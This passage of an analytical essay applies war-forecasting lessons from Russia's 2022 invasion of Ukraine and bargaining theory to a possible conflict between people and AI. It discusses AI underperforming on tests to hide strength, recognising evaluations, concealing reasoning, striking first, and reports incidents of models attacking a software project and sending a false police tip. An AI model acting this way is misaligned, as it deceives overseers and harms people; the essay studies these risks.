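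Dougherty thinks the analysts' mistake was to assume that Russia was competent. They knew its supply system was weak, but supposed that Russia knew this too and would choose limited aims. Michael Kofman gives this view some support in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics*, where he writes that the opening phase did not fit prewar expectations, but that after the first month the war began to resemble earlier conventional wars. Cohen and O'Brien reply that a bad plan from Putin cannot excuse the forecasts. They argue that under a better plan the supply system would still have failed and the columns would have been just as open to ambush, and they found no evidence that the general staff had objected to Putin's plan.

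The forecasts may also have been reasonable, and an unlikely outcome happened. The outcome of one war cannot prove a probability wrong, but it can be evidence for one forecast over another. If one analyst gave Russia a 95 per cent chance of taking Kyiv and a more cautious colleague gave it 60 per cent, Russia's failure was eight times as likely under the cautious forecast (40 per cent) as under the other (5 per cent).

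Analysts did not need a measure of morale to be cautious. Russia's advantage on the border was about 1.17 to 1. If differences in skill and will could have doubled or halved that ratio, then with a decisiveness of 3, Russia's chance of winning was between 17 and 93 per cent. Renz is right that nobody could have turned morale into a reliable number. That was a reason to give a wide range, but some published forecasts were specific to the day or even the hour.

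The forecasts may have affected the war. Cohen and O'Brien argue that Western governments sent Ukraine fewer weapons because experts thought it would lose anyway. Renz thinks this is hard to verify. If Cohen and O'Brien are right, the fall of Kyiv for lack of those weapons would have made the forecasts look correct, even though they had helped cause it.

### How both sides can expect to win

Russia's leaders expected to win within days, while Ukrainian officers were confident that their army could resist. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when two sides disagree in this way about their relative strength, and usually end once the fighting has brought them to agree.

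Rutland cites a finding that fits this view. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80 per cent of them. Selection may partly explain this. Of two equally strong countries, the one that overestimates itself is more likely to attack, so attackers will tend to be overconfident even if countries in general are not.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys lives and property, so two sides that agree on their chances of winning can both do better by dividing the prize than by fighting over it. Let the whole prize be worth 1. If a side believes it will win with probability *p*, and war would do it damage worth *c*, fighting is worth *p* − *c* to that side, and it will refuse any smaller share.

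| Each side's belief that it will win | Cost of war to each | Smallest shares they will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.70 |

If both sides believe they have a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.05, their demands add up to 1.10. There is only 1 to divide, so no division satisfies both. If war costs each of them 0.15, the same beliefs leave room for a deal. Beliefs that are too pessimistic also leave room for a deal, as in the last row. War follows only when the two sides' combined overconfidence exceeds the combined cost of fighting.

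Fearon argues that the two sides can't avoid this by sharing what they know, because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the stronger side can get at most 0.65, because its opponent will not accept less than 0.35. If it can persuade its opponent that the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, it can get up to 0.85. A weak side would make the same claim, so the opponent has little reason to believe it. Proof would be more convincing, but showing an enemy how an attack would work may let the enemy prevent it.

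Ukraine had this problem before the invasion. Cohen and O'Brien quote one report that described the Ukrainian military's "calm confidence" as difficult to understand. The confidence turned out to be justified, but a country trying to deter an invasion would have projected confidence either way.

### Goldstein's case for war between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects the two sides to find it unusually hard to agree on their chances of winning. There is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict. No such war has happened, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks instead of over territory. Some weapons that work on people would not affect software,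 AI systems would make decisions much faster than people, and researchers understand little about how these systems reach their goals.

Uncertainty alone would not cause a war, because both sides could be uncertain in the same way and reach the same estimate. Goldstein therefore gives separate reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, either side may bluff, and many people may still think of AI as a docile tool that could not win.

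This last possibility is particularly dangerous in the model. Suppose people are certain of victory and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. People will then demand at least 0.95, leaving the AI no more than 0.05, and the AI will do better to fight whenever it estimates its chance of winning at above 10 per cent. Human overconfidence could therefore lead to war even with an AI that expects to lose.

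Better measurement would help with disagreements about strength, and Goldstein recommends more of it, including tests of abilities that matter in war. But he also says war could start even if both sides knew their chances exactly, because AI systems are improving and people may doubt that any bargain made today will last.

For example, suppose that people would win a war against an AI with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.3 next year. The prize is worth 1 in each year, whoever wins a war this year keeps all of it for both years, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.05, or 1.55, to people. If they wait, the AI could offer them everything this year, but next year it would let them have at most 0.35, for a total of 1.35. The AI therefore can't offer enough to make waiting worthwhile unless it can make a binding promise about next year. An accurate forecast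 of the AI's progress could then give people a reason to attack it, and an AI that expected the attack would have a reason to strike first.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that bargaining theory does not require people and AI to negotiate explicitly, since an AI affects people through what it produces and the resources it uses. The paper also examines the hope that AI will keep depending on people. In Fearon's terms, an AI that needed people to run its power stations would lose a lot by fighting them, which would leave more room for a deal.

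The sides also have to estimate each other's intentions. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI gains by seizing control, the only stable outcome is conflict. If it doesn't, there are two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Peace then requires people to judge the AI's goals correctly, which could be even harder than judging its capabilities.

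The biggest limit on Goldstein's argument is that it excludes AI systems dramatically stronger than people. He compares a conflict with them to people stepping on ant-hills. If an AI would win with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.001 by fighting, it has no reason to leave people more than 0.011 of the prize. A peaceful bargain would still exist, but for people it would be almost the same as defeat. The usual argument that war is wasteful therefore offers people little protection against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

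### What each side could find out about the other

People have advantages in studying an AI that no general has had in studying an enemy. They can test copies of it as often as they like, whereas Western analysts could not test the Russian army in a trial invasion before the real one in 2022. People can also inspect the AI's internal workings, although they understand these only in part.

Testing one copy of an AI would not show how well many copies would work together in a conflict. Western analysts made a similar mistake when they studied Russia's aircraft and missiles one system at a time without asking whether the military could use them together.

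An AI cannot copy humanity, but it can read a great deal about people and may talk to millions of them, so it would probably predict many individuals well. Predicting how societies behave in a new emergency is harder. An AI that learned about Ukraine from Western publications available in early February 2022 would have read mostly the same confident forecasts as everyone else, and might well have repeated them.

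An AI can also misjudge its own chances, as KataGo did in the games it lost to the attacking program. A general AI with a similar blind spot could start a conflict it would lose. This would be lucky for people if it happened early and on a small scale, but even a failed attack could do great damage.

Bluffing may also work differently for an AI than for a state. In a negotiation, a side usually wants to look strong so that it gets a larger share. But a side that is planning a surprise, or waiting until it is stronger, wants to look weak. An AI in that position would have a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and people who read the results would overestimate their own chances.

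### Why tests before release find a minimum

Even if an AI isn't hiding anything, a test can miss some of what it can do. Completing a task shows that it has the ability, at least under those conditions, but it may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Getting a system to show its full ability is called elicitation, and testers can never be sure that they have finished it.

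In chess, for example, titotal's games against Stockfish made engines look weak at handicap play, but the engine Leela did far better once its developers had trained it for such games.

Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred independent attempts, it has about a 61 per cent chance of failing all of the first 50. Testers who stopped there would usually report that it couldn't do the task. After release, people might have it attempt the task a million times, and it would succeed about 10,000 times.

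An AI model's abilities can also grow after a test without any change to the model itself. Someone may connect it to better software, let it work for longer, or have several copies check one another's work. A test before release measures the model with the tools available at the time, but a conflict might come a year later.

Another problem is that some models recognise tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation may hide a dangerous tendency and, in principle, an ability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better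 at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. These findings make it harder to rule out that a model has concealed an ability, but they do not establish that any model has done so.

For these reasons, a careful test gives a lower bound on what a model can do at the task tested, but not on how well it would do in a conflict, which tests can overstate. Russia's large Zapad exercises of 2017 and 2021 impressed Western analysts, although they were closely scripted and few things could go wrong. AI models have also done much better on METR's tidy, checkable tasks than on ordinary work at the companies that build the models. A model could be better at hacking than its tests showed and still fail at a long campaign against people trying to stop it.

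### Small incidents as earlier evidence

Smaller clashes might show the size of the gap before a major conflict does. They would test both sides at once, with real people and real systems. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The Institute says no harm resulted, and it later replayed the scenario with other models (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they treated as real.

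Incidents can be especially useful for measuring the human side of the gap, which benchmarks leave out. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and nobody detected and reported this for two months. The tip did little because the site had marked it as spam, but the delay is more informative, because in a real conflict people would have to notice an AI's actions before they could respond.

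The forecasts about Ukraine show how people can misread such evidence. Russia took Crimea in 2014 almost without resistance, and many Western politicians concluded that its army had become formidable. Renz recounts that specialists objected at the time, because an operation that met so little resistance could not show how the army would perform against a capable enemy. The fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, was a better guide. Russia made no major advance there after early 2015, while Ukraine's army steadily improved, but most analysts still gave Crimea too much weight and did not change their forecasts.

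The list of known incidents is also incomplete. Two teams who search the same records independently can estimate how many incidents they both missed. If one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were 30 in total, and both teams missed 5. This method works only if every incident is about equally easy to find. If an AI hid some incidents well, both teams would miss them, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

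Known incidents will also tend to come from systems that act carelessly or overrate their chances, so they may make AI look weaker than it is. A capable AI that was willing to wait would cause none. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI is harmless, a 10 per cent chance that it is hostile but clumsy, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hostile and patient. A hostile but clumsy AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible incident each year, and the other two kinds never cause one. After a year without incidents, the chance that the AI is hostile but clumsy falls to about 5 per cent, while the chance that it is hostile and patient rises slightly, to 10.5 per cent.
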